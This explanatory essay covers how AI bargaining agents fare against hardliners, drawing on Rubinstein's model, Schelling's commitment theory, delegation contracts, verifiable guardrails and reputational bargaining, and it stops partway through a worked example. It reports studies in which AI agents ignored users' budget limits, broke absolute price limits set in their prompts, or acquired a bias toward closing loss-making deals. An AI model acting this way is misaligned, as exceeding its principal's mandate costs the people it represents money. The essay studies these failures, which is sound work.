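# Agreement-seeking AI agents facing hardliners, walk-away threats and exploding offers

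## Bargaining over a surplus, and what makes an agent agreement-seeking

Bargaining is how two parties settle the terms of a deal that both would rather make than miss. A buyer and a seller haggling over a used car both want the sale but disagree about the price. Wage talks, supply contracts and out-of-court settlements combine shared and opposing interests in the same way. Economists have studied bargaining mathematically since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with people and firms in mind. Software agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now bargain too. They read the other side's messages, write replies, and make or accept offers on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal. The other side is called the counterparty.

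Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining between AI agents with real goods. In interviews of less than ten minutes, 69 employees of the AI company told its model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each got a budget of $100. Claude agents then spent a week posting listings, haggling and closing deals on the office messaging system, without human approval or intervention. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some people had a weaker model as their agent and did not notice the difference in results. For example, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model was selling and $38 when the weaker one was.

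When an agent can accept offers on a principal's behalf, the principal bears the losses from the agent's bad habits. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, adds that a firm can use agents in many small negotiations that employees would not have time for, which multiplies systematic errors along with the gains. One suspected bad habit is agreeableness. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes commercial agents on both sides of a sale as "trained to be helpful and agreeable". In its simulated car purchases, seller agents gave buyers the models, colours and interiors they wanted, while final prices moved by less than $1,000. An agent like that might do badly against a hardliner, a party that makes one demand and will accept nothing less. Schelling provided a theoretical basis for this worry in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued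 that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede.

### One sale, $100 to divide

Suppose an AI agent wants to buy an item for a principal who values it at $200, and supplying the item costs the seller $100. At a price of p dollars, the principal gains 200 − p and the seller gains p − 100. Whatever the price, their combined gain compared with no deal is $100, which is called the surplus. At a price of $170, the seller gets 70% of the surplus and the principal gets 30%.

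Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which a deal leaves it no worse off than no deal. The seller's is $100 and the buyer's is $200. A party's outside option is what it can get elsewhere if it leaves the negotiation, and a good one moves its reservation price. If a second seller offers the identical item for $170, the buyer can gain $30 by leaving, so it should pay the first seller no more than $170, which leaves only $70 of surplus between them. In the basic version of the example, neither side has such an alternative.

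If the buyer and the seller part without a deal, they forgo $100. This is a deadlock, a failure to agree when a deal would have benefited both sides. If the seller's cost were $220, no price would suit both sides, so the buyer should leave, and the failure to agree would not be a deadlock. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for negotiating agents, includes such cases and records how each negotiation ended, which distinguishes a disciplined exit from a timeout or a walk-out by the other side. Counting only closed deals would reward an agent for buying at a loss. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites earlier work by Zhu and colleagues on automated consumer bargaining that found errors of both kinds, with some agents ignoring their users' budget limits and others reaching deadlock despite overlapping interests.

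The reservation prices limit the price to between $100 and $200 but don't determine it. Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place", because at any price in the range at least one party would have been willing to give up more, and the other party knows it. If the price is $150, the buyer would have paid $160 rather than lose the item, so the seller has a reason to hold out for more. But the seller would have taken $140, so the buyer also has a reason to hold out for less.

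The price depends on what each side expects the other to accept, and those expectations can support any split of the surplus. If the buyer is certain that the seller will never go below $180, the buyer does best to pay $180, and if the seller is certain that the buyer will pay $180 and no more, the seller does best to ask for $180. The same reasoning holds at $120.

A range of acceptable prices also does not mean that both sides want the deal equally, and *Negotiation Impasses*, a review of failed negotiations by Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2021), starts from this point. At a price of $190, the buyer's principal stands to lose $10 if the talks collapse, while the seller stands to lose $90. The buyer therefore has some reason to doubt that a seller demanding $190 would let the talks fail rather than accept less.

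### What patience would give each side

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how bargaining can produce a definite price without either side using tricks. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers. The side that receives an offer either accepts it, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next one. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ of its value now. This fraction, called the discount factor, measures a party's patience. The closer it is to 1, the less the party minds waiting.

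Let x be the fraction of the surplus that the seller gets when it is the seller's turn to offer, and y the fraction that the buyer gets when it is the buyer's turn. The seller wants to offer the buyer just enough to make refusal pointless. By refusing, the buyer would get y one round later, worth δ_B·y today, so the seller leaves it exactly that much: 1 − x = δ_B·y. The buyer reasons in the same way on its own turn, which gives 1 − y = δ_S·x. Solving the two equations for x and converting the share into a price gives, for a seller who moves first with cost c and a buyer with value v:

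p = c + (v − c) × (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_S·δ_B)

With c = 100, v = 200 and both discount factors at 0.9, the price is $152.63. It is slightly above $150 because the seller moves first, and this advantage shrinks to zero as both sides approach perfect patience. Differences in patience affect the price far more. If the buyer's factor drops to 0.5 while the seller's stays at 0.9, the price rises to $190.91. If the two factors are swapped, it falls to $118.18.

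In this model, empty threats have no effect. Suppose the buyer announces that it will never pay more than $110. The seller still asks for $152.63, because at that price the buyer gains $47.37 at once and can do no better by refusing and waiting for its own turn. The rules give the buyer no way to commit to refusing. The model therefore serves as the benchmark for bargaining without commitment. In it, two equally patient parties agree in the first round and split the surplus roughly in half. This result assumes that each side knows the other's reservation price and patience, which real bargainers usually have to guess.

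Language models fit the pattern better than one might expect. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now an old model, bargain with full knowledge of each other's limits. They held the seller's cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value in steps to $2,900. Once the surplus was large enough, the seller's share of it stayed roughly constant, as Rubinstein's formula predicts, and the researchers used that share to calculate the discount factor implied by the agents' behavior. It was about 0.59 when the prompt called for patience and about 0.28 when the prompt described a busy agent that wants to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price. In the running example, those figures would mean prices of about $163 and $178. The second figure may reflect plain obedience rather than impatience, since the prompt came close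 to telling the agents to concede, but the cost to the principal is the same either way.

### The value of a deal beyond its terms

An agreement-seeking agent can be defined by how it ranks its choices, which is more exact than calling it "agreeable", a word too vague to test. In the running example, an agent that serves only its principal's interest values a deal at 200 − p and no deal at zero, so it accepts any price up to $200. An agreement-seeking agent acts as if a deal had value beyond its terms, or as if ending without one carried an extra penalty. In the simplest case, it adds a bonus b to every deal, valuing it at 200 − p + b, and so accepts any price up to 200 + b.

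With b = $30, the agent will pay $230 for an item worth $200. A seller who knows this can demand $230 and gain $130 from a sale whose whole surplus was $100. The principal loses the other $30. So an agreement-seeking agent can give away more than the whole surplus, leaving its principal worse off than if it had sent no agent.

Even a counterparty that cannot commit to a position profits from the bonus if it knows about it. In Rubinstein's model, the seller would bargain as if the item were worth $230 to the buyer, and with both discount factors at 0.9, the price would rise from $152.63 to $168.42. The higher price is still well within the principal's limit, so a check that the agent never paid more than $200 would not detect the increase.

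Such a bonus can arise by accident, as Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many negotiations and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The part of the score that depended on the outcome was the share of the surplus the model captured. A buyer with a $200 limit would score 0.1 for closing at $190, since that captures a tenth of the surplus, but 0 for either walking away or closing at a loss at $210. Because a deal could never score below a walk-away, closing was the safe choice whenever a model was unsure whether a deal was good. Bergemann and colleagues call the result a "deal-closing bias". After this training, the smaller of their two models accepted loss-making prices more often as a seller, while the larger one hardly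 changed. They propose adding an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price.

Fast concessions are poor evidence of a high b. In a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran among five models, the buyer that conceded fastest captured the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals. An agent that wanted agreement above all else would be unlikely to bargain that way.

### Four traits behind the same concession

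At least four traits can make an agent give in to a hard demand, and an observer sees only the concession, not the trait behind it. The agent may value reaching a deal for its own sake, be averse to ending the talks, be impatient, or believe the other side too readily. Only the first two make an agent agreement-seeking in the strict sense. The other two also lead to bad prices, and a remedy for one trait can leave the rest unchanged.

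One decision shows how they differ. The seller demands $190 and calls the price final. The buyer's agent assigns probability q to this being true. If it is true, refusing ends the talks with no deal. If the seller is an imitator, a party that could concede but behaves like a hardliner to gain, refusing brings the price down to $150 in the next round. A patient agent with none of the four traits compares a sure gain of $10 from accepting with a 1 − q chance of gaining $50 from refusing. It accepts when q is at least 80%. The table changes one part of this example at a time.

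| Trait of the buyer's agent | Change to the calculation | Accepts $190 if it thinks the demand is final with probability of at least | Tactic that exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four | None | 80% | A demand that really is final |
| Values a deal for itself | Adds $30 to any deal | 50% | A fixed demand, pushed past the principal's limit |
| Averse to ending the talks | Subtracts $30 if the talks end without a deal | 50% | A threat to walk away |
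| Impatient | Counts a gain one round later at half its value | 60% | Stalling, or an offer that lapses before the agent can look elsewhere |
| Too ready to believe claims | None, but the agent sets q too high | 80% | False claims of a final price, a deadline or a rival buyer |

Valuing a deal and dreading a breakdown look identical in the table, and in a single negotiation with no alternatives they are. An outside option separates them. Let a second seller offer the item at $170. An agent that adds $30 to any deal would collect the same $30 from the second seller, so the bonus cancels out and the agent refuses to pay the first seller more than $170, just as it should. An agent that suffers $30 worth of aversion whenever it breaks off talks pays that penalty by leaving, whatever awaits it elsewhere, and it will go on paying the first seller up to $200. Access to other sellers therefore disciplines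 the first agent and does little for the second. (If training scores each negotiation separately, the bonus attaches to this deal alone and the cure fails there too.)

People show both traits. *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (Tuncel, Mislin and colleagues, 2016) found that participants chose a personally worse option more often when it was labelled "Agreement" than when it was labelled "Option A", and avoided a better one more often when it was labelled "Impasse" than when it was labelled "Option B". In one of the seven experiments, described by the Association for Psychological Science in *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No*, 561 people chose between splits such as $35 for themselves and $40 for a stranger, or $40 for themselves and $36 for the stranger. About 15% took the worse option when the labels were neutral, and about 30% took it when it was labelled "Agreement" and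 the alternative "Impasse". Generosity may explain some of the 15%, but it cannot explain why the figure doubled when the labels changed. Accepting a deal worse than one's best alternative is called the agreement trap. In a simulated property sale where the right outcome was no deal, *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* found that people negotiating alone fell into it more often than teams of two or three.

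It is not known whether language models have picked up the same preference from human text, but some transcripts suggest they might have. Deng and colleagues report that in early trials their agents tended to treat the worst acceptable price as a target. Later instructions stressing that the limit was absolute nearly eliminated this problem. In rare cases an agent still accepted a price beyond its limit after a long exchange, explaining that the price was close to the limit.

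Impatience works differently. It reduces the value an agent places on holding out, but it never pushes the agent past its reservation price, because a loss today is worse than no deal however heavily the agent discounts the future. A counterparty can exploit impatience without making threats, by answering slowly. Exploding offers, which lapse before the recipient can learn what its alternatives are, also work better on an impatient agent, because such an agent puts little value on what a search would turn up.

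Credulity distorts an agent's estimate of the situation without changing its aims. An agent that takes "final price" at face value has q close to 100% and gives in to every imitator, even if it is perfectly patient and places no value on reaching a deal for its own sake. There is some evidence that sellers can persuade agents. Venkit and colleagues tested how far a seller agent could move a buyer agent away from the product it preferred, for example from a BMW 3 Series to a Tesla, and found that product photos and social-media-style posts made the persuasion about 17% more effective than text alone. But those buyers changed their minds about the products. An agent might be open to that kind of persuasion without being prone to believe falsely that a seller cannot go below $190, or the reverse.

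### An ordinary buyer gives way too

In the table's first row, an agent with none of the four traits still accepts $190 when it is sure enough that the demand is final, because $10 is better than nothing. If it is certain, it accepts $199 as well. Schelling treated this as true of any bargainer, since "one always would take less rather than reach no agreement at all". A skilled human buyer with no other source of the item is in the same position. An agent can therefore be vulnerable to commitment without any defect in its training, as long as it prefers a small gain to none and the other side can make its refusal to move believable.

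Take an even split at $150 as the fair comparison. A committed seller can push an ordinary buyer to $200, which costs the principal $50. The same seller can push an agent with a $30 bonus to $230, which costs the principal $80. Ordinary self-interest accounts for $50 of that loss, so training the agent to be less agreeable would save only the other $30. If a second seller had been ready to sell at $170, the ordinary buyer would have lost only $20. An agent that already respects its principal's limit therefore gains more from having a better alternative than from being trained to be less agreeable.

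All this concerns a buyer that knows the seller will not move. Real agents have to infer this from words that a bluffing seller could also use, and some will refuse the offer. A hardliner who demands $190 gains $90 if the buyer accepts and nothing otherwise, while ordinary bargaining would have earned the seller about $50. The hard line therefore earns more only if buyers accept more than five times in nine, or about 56% of the time. Below that rate, the hardliner still takes most of the surplus in the deals it closes but earns less on average than a seller who splits the difference. Judging whether a hardliner systematically takes the surplus from a reasonable agent therefore requires counting the deals that fail as well as the prices in those that close, and the answer depends on what makes a refusal to move believable.

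## Commitment as a source of bargaining power

Schelling started from the fact that true claims are easier to prove than false ones. A bargainer who wants the other side to believe that he cannot concede should therefore make himself unable to. This reverses the usual notion of bargaining strength, since the other side can press a party to concede if it is free to do so. Schelling had the idea as a graduate student, as he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), and saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations before he wrote the essay.

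### The house and the $5,000 bet

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. Schelling gives no minimum price for the seller, so suppose it is $12,000. The buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Then he shows the bet to the seller.

The situation alone leaves the price open between $12,000 and $20,000, but the buyer irrevocably gives up his freedom to pay more than $16,000. At $16,000 he gains $4,000. At $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001 including the forfeit, so he would rather go without it at that price or any higher one. He can therefore refuse to pay more without bluffing. The seller sees that he has committed himself and must now choose between $16,000 and no sale, so the seller does best to take the money.

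The forfeit has to be larger than $4,000, the gap between what the house is worth to the buyer and the ceiling he has chosen. If he had bet only $3,000, he would still have been willing to pay $17,000, since the price and the forfeit together would come to $20,000, which is what the house is worth to him. A seller who worked this out could demand $17,000 and leave him with no gain.

### Where the argument breaks down

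The bet works only if it is binding, and the seller can undo it by offering the third party $200 to cancel. If the third party refuses, the seller says, he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The third party is better off taking the $200, and the buyer and seller then go back to haggling over the full price range. One remedy is for the buyer to bet with so many people that it is impractical for the seller to approach them all. Schelling also imagined businesses that would hold such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

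The seller must also know about the commitment and believe it. Suppose the buyer makes his bet in secret. The seller sees only a man who turns down $17,000, takes this for ordinary haggling, and holds out for a better price that never comes. The buyer has given up his flexibility and got nothing for it. (For the same reason, a party that expects a threat can gain by being out of reach before the other side commits.)

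To show why timing matters, Schelling described a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. The first person to make such an offer wins. If the seller first offers to sell at $19,000, the buyer can only accept or refuse. If they bargain by post and each letter binds its writer on signing, their letters may cross and the sale may be lost. This risk exists whenever both sides can commit.

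Finally, accepting must leave the other side better off than refusing. If someone else has already offered the seller $17,000, a ceiling of $16,000 prevents a deal that would have been worth $3,000 to the buyer and seller together. Schelling allowed that even a seller with no other buyer may keep the house out of spite. Doing so costs the seller $4,000 when the ceiling is $16,000 but only $100 when it is $12,100, so a buyer who commits to a lower ceiling runs a greater risk of refusal.

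An agreement-seeking agent reduces this risk for the party that commits. In the sale with $100 to divide, a seller who overestimates the buyer's $200 limit and commits to $210 gets nothing from an ordinary buyer, but still sells to an agent that treats any deal as worth an extra $30. In a 1956 footnote, Schelling mentioned agents and employees whose rewards depend more on reaching agreement than on the terms. He suggested that their overriding concern may be to keep the other side from committing by mistake to something the agents or employees are not free to accept.

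### Threats, promises and warnings

The buyer's bet fixes what the buyer himself will do, whereas a threat fixes how the threatener will respond to someone else's action. The threatener would rather not carry out that response when the time comes. For example, a union that threatens a long strike over a few cents an hour would lose more from striking than it could gain. If the union would gain from the strike, it is only giving a warning, which is a true statement about what it will want to do anyway. A warning needs evidence to be believed, while a threat needs a commitment. A seller who says "I will end the talks" is giving a warning if he has a better offer in hand and making a threat if he doesn't.

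A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can enforce it or waive it. Schelling pointed out that companies could not borrow money without the "right" to be sued. The house buyer needs to make his bet with a third party because, if he made it with the seller, the seller would waive it and ask for $18,000.

Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that threats and promises are valuable only for influencing what the other side does, so once the other side has acted, there may be no reason to carry them out. Courts can enforce some of them, but then something must bind the officials who run the courts to enforce them.

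### Ways to bind oneself

Myerson argues that reputation can give a party a reason to keep its word, but only if it will meet its partner again. In his example, a party could gain 20 today by taking advantage of its partner. Tomorrow the two will meet again, and each will gain 50 if they are on good terms or 20 if they are on bad terms. Cheating today would therefore reduce the party's gain tomorrow by 30, so it does better to keep its word as long as a gain tomorrow is worth more than two-thirds of the same gain today.

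A reputation can support a refusal to concede in the same way. A union that bargains with many employers can say that a concession to one would badly weaken its position with the rest, while an employer that deals with only one union can't make the same argument. But outsiders must be able to see both the opening demand and the final settlement, or the bargainer can retreat without hurting its reputation. A bargainer who seems too stubborn or unreasonable to retreat may not need outsiders to be watching.

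Negotiators can deliberately create the audience by making public statements. Schelling described union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only an incompetent negotiator would accept less. They then cannot accept less without losing their jobs. A demand is also more credible if it rests on a principle. Few people would believe that a union could never accept less than $2.07½, but more might believe that it would not give up a cost-of-living formula that produces the same figure.

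The most relevant method for AI agents is to send a representative with a limited mandate. Schelling imagined a board of directors that authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 for the house and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, the mandate commits the buyer as the $5,000 bet did, but there is no third party for the seller to pay off. Similarly, American negotiators can hold firm on tariffs when the law limits what they can concede and Congress will not meet in time to change it. A representative can also make a threat more credible by having different incentives. An insurance company that threatens to sue over a minor accident is more convincing than a motorist, because the company has future claims to think about.

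### What a delegate's contract can and cannot commit

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990), in *Observable Contracts*, studied games in which players act through agents whose contracts everyone knows. They showed that the right contracts can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the game's only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. In the $100 sale, every price from $100 to $200 meets this condition, so a principal's visible instructions could in theory be worth almost the whole surplus.

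*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates the mechanism with a small example. A proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts the low offer, because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes it. If the responder instead hires a delegate whose contract pays only for rejecting the low offer or accepting the high one, a proposer who can read the contract makes the high offer. The responder then receives $5 minus the cost of the delegate, which is more than bargaining in person would bring if that cost is under $4.

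If the proposer can't read the contract, the responder has an incentive to pretend that the contract is tough. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts generally do not commit anyone. Under standard assumptions about how principals pay their agents, playing through agents with secret contracts leads to the same equilibrium outcomes as playing without agents, though Katz found exceptions when those assumptions fail.

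Koçkesen and Ok argue that hiring a delegate can give the responder some bargaining power even if the contract is secret, because the proposer can still see that the responder has hired someone. Nobody would pay a delegate just to accept $1, so the proposer should infer that the contract is tough. This inference is much weaker for AI agents. People use them because they are cheap and save time, so a seller who meets one learns little about its instructions.

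Even a visible contract fails as a commitment if the principal can rewrite it during the talks. Suppose the proposer ignores the tough contract and makes the low offer anyway. The responder and the delegate could then cancel the contract, accept the $1 and share it. A proposer who expects this has no reason to offer more, which is why Koçkesen and Ok assume that the contract cannot change once the game has begun. However, *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that contracts between firms' owners and managers keep their strategic value even when the owners can revise them before they become common knowledge at the start of the game.

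### Whether a counterparty can check an AI agent's mandate

An AI agent usually gets its mandate in a system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. The counterparty cannot see this prompt, and the operator can change it in seconds. So an agent that tells a seller "I am not authorised to go above $120" is making an unsupported claim, even if it is true. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* suggests that ordinary engineering choices, such as a cap on the number of bargaining rounds or an automatic check on profits, could serve as commitments. The seller would then need proof that the limit exists, that the agent cannot exceed it, and that the principal cannot lift it before the talks end.

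The technology for the first kind of proof exists. Some processors have a sealed-off area, called a trusted execution environment, that protects a program from outside interference. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that this hardware can give an outsider cryptographic proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system in which a public program containing a known rule surrounds a private agent and handles all its inputs and outputs. Each reply carries a signed record showing that the rule was in force. A buyer could use such a system to prove that a program blocks any offer above $120 while keeping the rest of its strategy secret.

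A model may disobey an instruction even when there is proof that it received it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares a digital fingerprint of an agent's system prompt with the approved version before the agent runs. That would detect tampering, but the agents that Deng and colleagues tested occasionally broke price limits stated as absolute in their prompts. The fingerprint check also ran only in a simulation and produced no signed report for outsiders. A limit outside the model is more dependable. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent must supply a proof that each action respects the contract, for example a spending cap of 2,000, and a separate checker blocks the action if the proof fails. Even an agent desperate for a deal then cannot overspend. Computing overhead should not be a major obstacle, since a price check is a very small component and *VET Your Agent* (2025)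 finds purely cryptographic proofs suitable for small components, though impractical for the largest language models.

Proving that the principal cannot raise the limit is harder. A seller may be certain that this agent will never pay more than $120, but the principal can shut it down and start another with a limit of $150, or contact the seller directly. Schelling's board could not do this because it could not meet for months. An AI agent's principal would need a comparable obstacle, such as a deposit that a third party keeps if the principal pays more than $120 by any route.

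New payment systems for AI agents are far from providing this kind of commitment. Under AP2, a protocol that Google proposed with PayPal and other companies, users sign mandates and merchants check that an agent has approval to buy particular items. Mehrotra (2025) of PayPal gives the example of an agent that buys sneakers once the price meets a set condition. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* adds a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. These systems are meant to protect against unauthorised purchases, which does not require preventing a user from signing a new mandate with a higher limit.

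Showing the seller a limit that the user can raise may even harm the buyer. If an item is worth $200 to the buyer and its agent reveals a cap of $200, the seller learns exactly how much to demand. A cap of $120 helps the buyer only if the seller believes it is final. Nishant Kaushik of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, writes that Verifiable Intent can show merchants and card issuers different parts of a mandate. A buyer could use this feature to hide a limit based on what the item is worth to it and disclose one it has adopted as a commitment.

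Readable instructions can also help both sides. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) describes a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's type. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each spouse 30, mutual aggression gives each 20, and an aggressive spouse facing a cooperative one gets 50 and leaves the other with 0. Without lawyers, each spouse does better by being aggressive, so both end up with 20. With lawyers available, hiring the flexible one is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, and if both choose it, both get 30. To protect themselves from hardliners without being hardliners towards everyone, two AI agents could each follow a similar rule and accept $150 from any agent whose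 code shows that it will do the same, but otherwise hold firm.

### An experiment on how hard people push

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, gave people a way to commit that met Schelling's conditions almost perfectly. They had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over €12 for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. The proposer offered a split, and the responder set the smallest share they would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing, so a deal gave the pair €10 more than no deal.

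A third of the students played this game with the responder's minimum hidden from the proposer. For another third, the responder announced an unbreakable minimum before the proposer made an offer. In the rest of the sessions, both sides could announce such minimums simultaneously. If everyone cared only about money, a proposer facing a hidden minimum would keep virtually everything, while a responder who could commit first would demand €10 and the proposer would accept the remaining €2.

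Responders used their power gently, with commitments that averaged about €6.40 and clustered around an even split. None demanded €10, although seven proposers claimed at least that much, 39 times in all. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that a taste for equal shares cannot fully explain this restraint, because it would have held back the proposers too. They think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities fit better, because a harsh commitment leaves the proposer almost no choice and invites retaliation.

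Nor did the responders' gains come mainly from the proposers. By the last round, a responder who alone could commit earned about €5.90, compared with €3.60 in the game without commitment. Proposers earned roughly €5.70 and €5.90 in the same two games, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed, as commitment raised the chance of agreement by about 21 percentage points. A visible minimum told proposers what they had to offer, so they no longer had to guess. When both sides could commit, they converged on equal shares and almost always agreed. (The study's conclusion describes responders who alone could commit as out-earning proposers, but its statistical test found no difference over the whole experiment.)

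Two earlier experiments that Chlaß and Miettinen discuss fit the theory more closely. Fershtman and Gneezy found in 2001 that either side benefited from sending a delegate with visible incentives. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, responders chose the minimum they would accept and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to hold responders to their minimum, but many responders chose one that was too small.

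The Jena results are therefore better evidence of how hard people choose to push than of how much a hardliner could get. Since no responder committed to €10, the experiment did not test whether proposers would have accepted €2 or refused out of anger. A company that writes instructions for an AI agent may have fewer scruples than a student, and it can have the agent make the same extreme demand thousands of times to see how often the other side accepts.

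## Apparent irrationality and a reputation for never conceding

A bargainer who cannot prove he is unable to concede may still gain if others suspect he is too unreasonable to do so. Schelling observed in his 1956 essay that a sophisticated negotiator may have trouble seeming as obstinate as someone who really is. In his example, a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The same threat from a calm man would be less believable, because he would plainly have nothing to gain by carrying it out.

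In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling concluded that visible rationality can be a handicap. Others can ignore the threats of someone who always does what is best for him at the moment, so it can be rational to want to seem less than fully rational.

Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear strategy analyst, developed the idea in public lectures in 1959, including one titled "The Political Uses of Madness". In his version, the victim of a threat compares how bad it would be to give in with how bad the punishment would be, and gives in if the punishment seems likely enough. The threatener only has to raise the chance that he is mad above what the victim can accept, without convincing anyone that he actually is.

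Suppose that in the $100 sale the two sides are about to agree on $150, and the seller threatens to walk away unless the buyer pays $160. Giving in costs the buyer $10, while losing the deal costs $50, so the buyer should pay if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the seller means it. For a demand of $190, that threshold is 80%. A seller who seems slightly erratic can therefore get a little more than a reasonable one, but only a seller who seems thoroughly unreasonable can get nearly all the gain from the deal.

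### Leaders with a reputation for madness

Richard Nixon adopted the idea as president, and political scientists call it the Madman Theory. Donald Trump has also claimed success for it. *Four Types of Madness* (2019) says that in February 2019 Trump acknowledged that people had called his earlier approach to North Korea "crazy", and took credit for using it to bring the country to the negotiating table. The manuscript also cites the political scientist Stephen Walt, who finds it hard to name leaders with a reputation for madness who succeeded in foreign policy.

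Roseanne McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* was the first large-scale statistical test of how perceived madness affects general deterrence (discouraging other states from starting a dispute) and bargaining once a crisis has begun. It used news reports to measure how far observers perceived each leader as mad. Perceived madness harmed general deterrence. In crises it was sometimes harmful too, but could help under certain conditions, according to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *The Madman Theory* (2020). McManus (2019) later reported that a coding error had affected all the main regressions, but that most of the changes left the conclusions intact.

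McManus attributes the harm to a commitment problem. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, CEIBS's summary of McManus's research, explains that a reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more believable but promises of peace less so. An adversary has little reason to concede if it expects the leader to attack anyway. This problem is worst for leaders with a very strong reputation for madness.

The same problem arises in a sale if one side has to trust the other after they agree. Suppose the buyer must pay the erratic seller $160 in advance and thinks there is a 20% chance that the item never arrives. The item is then worth only $160 to the buyer on average, so giving in brings no gain. Payment on delivery would solve this. A seller in ordinary commerce can thus be unreasonable about the price and reliable about everything else, an option that a head of state with nuclear weapons does not have. (Researchers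 have since put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises as well.)

### A contest of waiting

Abreu and Gul (2000) modelled this narrower kind of unreasonableness in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Each side has a small probability z of being a true hardliner with a fixed demand. Otherwise it is flexible, and would rather take what the other side leaves than get nothing. Neither side knows whether the other is a true hardliner, so a flexible side can imitate one.

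Hardliners need not be irrational, although Abreu and Gul call them that. *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of this research by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), describes a model by Basak in which some bargainers get negative value from any share below a certain level. These bargainers therefore have an ordinary reason to hold out, and they behave exactly like Abreu and Gul's hardliners.

A party that lowers its demand shows that it is flexible. While the other side may still be a hardliner, showing this is about as bad as giving in completely, so at any moment each side effectively chooses between holding out and conceding. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul proved that if both sides can make offers frequently, the result does not depend on details such as whose turn it is, which matter greatly in Rubinstein's model.

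Suppose sides i and j demand shares a_i and a_j, which add up to more than the whole surplus of 1. Each side's gains lose value over time at its discount rate, r_i or r_j. A rate of 0.1 per day corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9 per day. If j concedes now, it gets 1 − a_i. If it waits for a short time dt, it loses r_j(1 − a_i)dt because that gain comes later. But i may concede in the meantime, and j would then get a_j, which is a_j − (1 − a_i) = a_i + a_j − 1 more than it would get by conceding.

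Let λ_i be the rate at which i concedes, so that the chance of its conceding during dt is λ_i·dt. Side j is indifferent between conceding and waiting when the cost of waiting equals the expected benefit:

r_j(1 − a_i) = λ_i(a_i + a_j − 1)

λ_i = r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, so this balance has to hold. If i were more likely than this to concede at any moment, j would wait, and if i were less likely to, j would do better to concede sooner. The rate at which i concedes therefore depends on j's impatience rather than i's own. A more impatient j will keep waiting only if i concedes faster.

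Only flexible parties ever concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be a true hardliner. If i does not concede at the very start, this probability, which is its reputation, grows from z_i to z_i·e^(λ_i·t) after time t. It would reach 100% at

T_i = −ln(z_i) / λ_i

Both reputations must reach 100% at the same time. Suppose the seller's got there first. A flexible buyer would then know that waiting was hopeless and would give in at once. But a flexible seller who saw this coming would have stopped conceding shortly before, to collect the prize, and the balance would fail. Fanning and Wolitzky compare the contest to a race in which the slower side needs a head start. It gets one by conceding with some probability at the very beginning, because if it is then still holding out, its reputation jumps. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*,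 gives the probability that the slower side i concedes immediately as

1 − z_i · z_j^(−λ_i/λ_j)

### When each side demands $80

Suppose the seller demands $80 of the $100 surplus, a price of $180, and the buyer's AI agent demands $80 for its principal, a price of $120. Both have a discount rate of 0.1 per day. Each side then has roughly a 3.3% chance of conceding each day (0.1 × 0.2 / 0.6).

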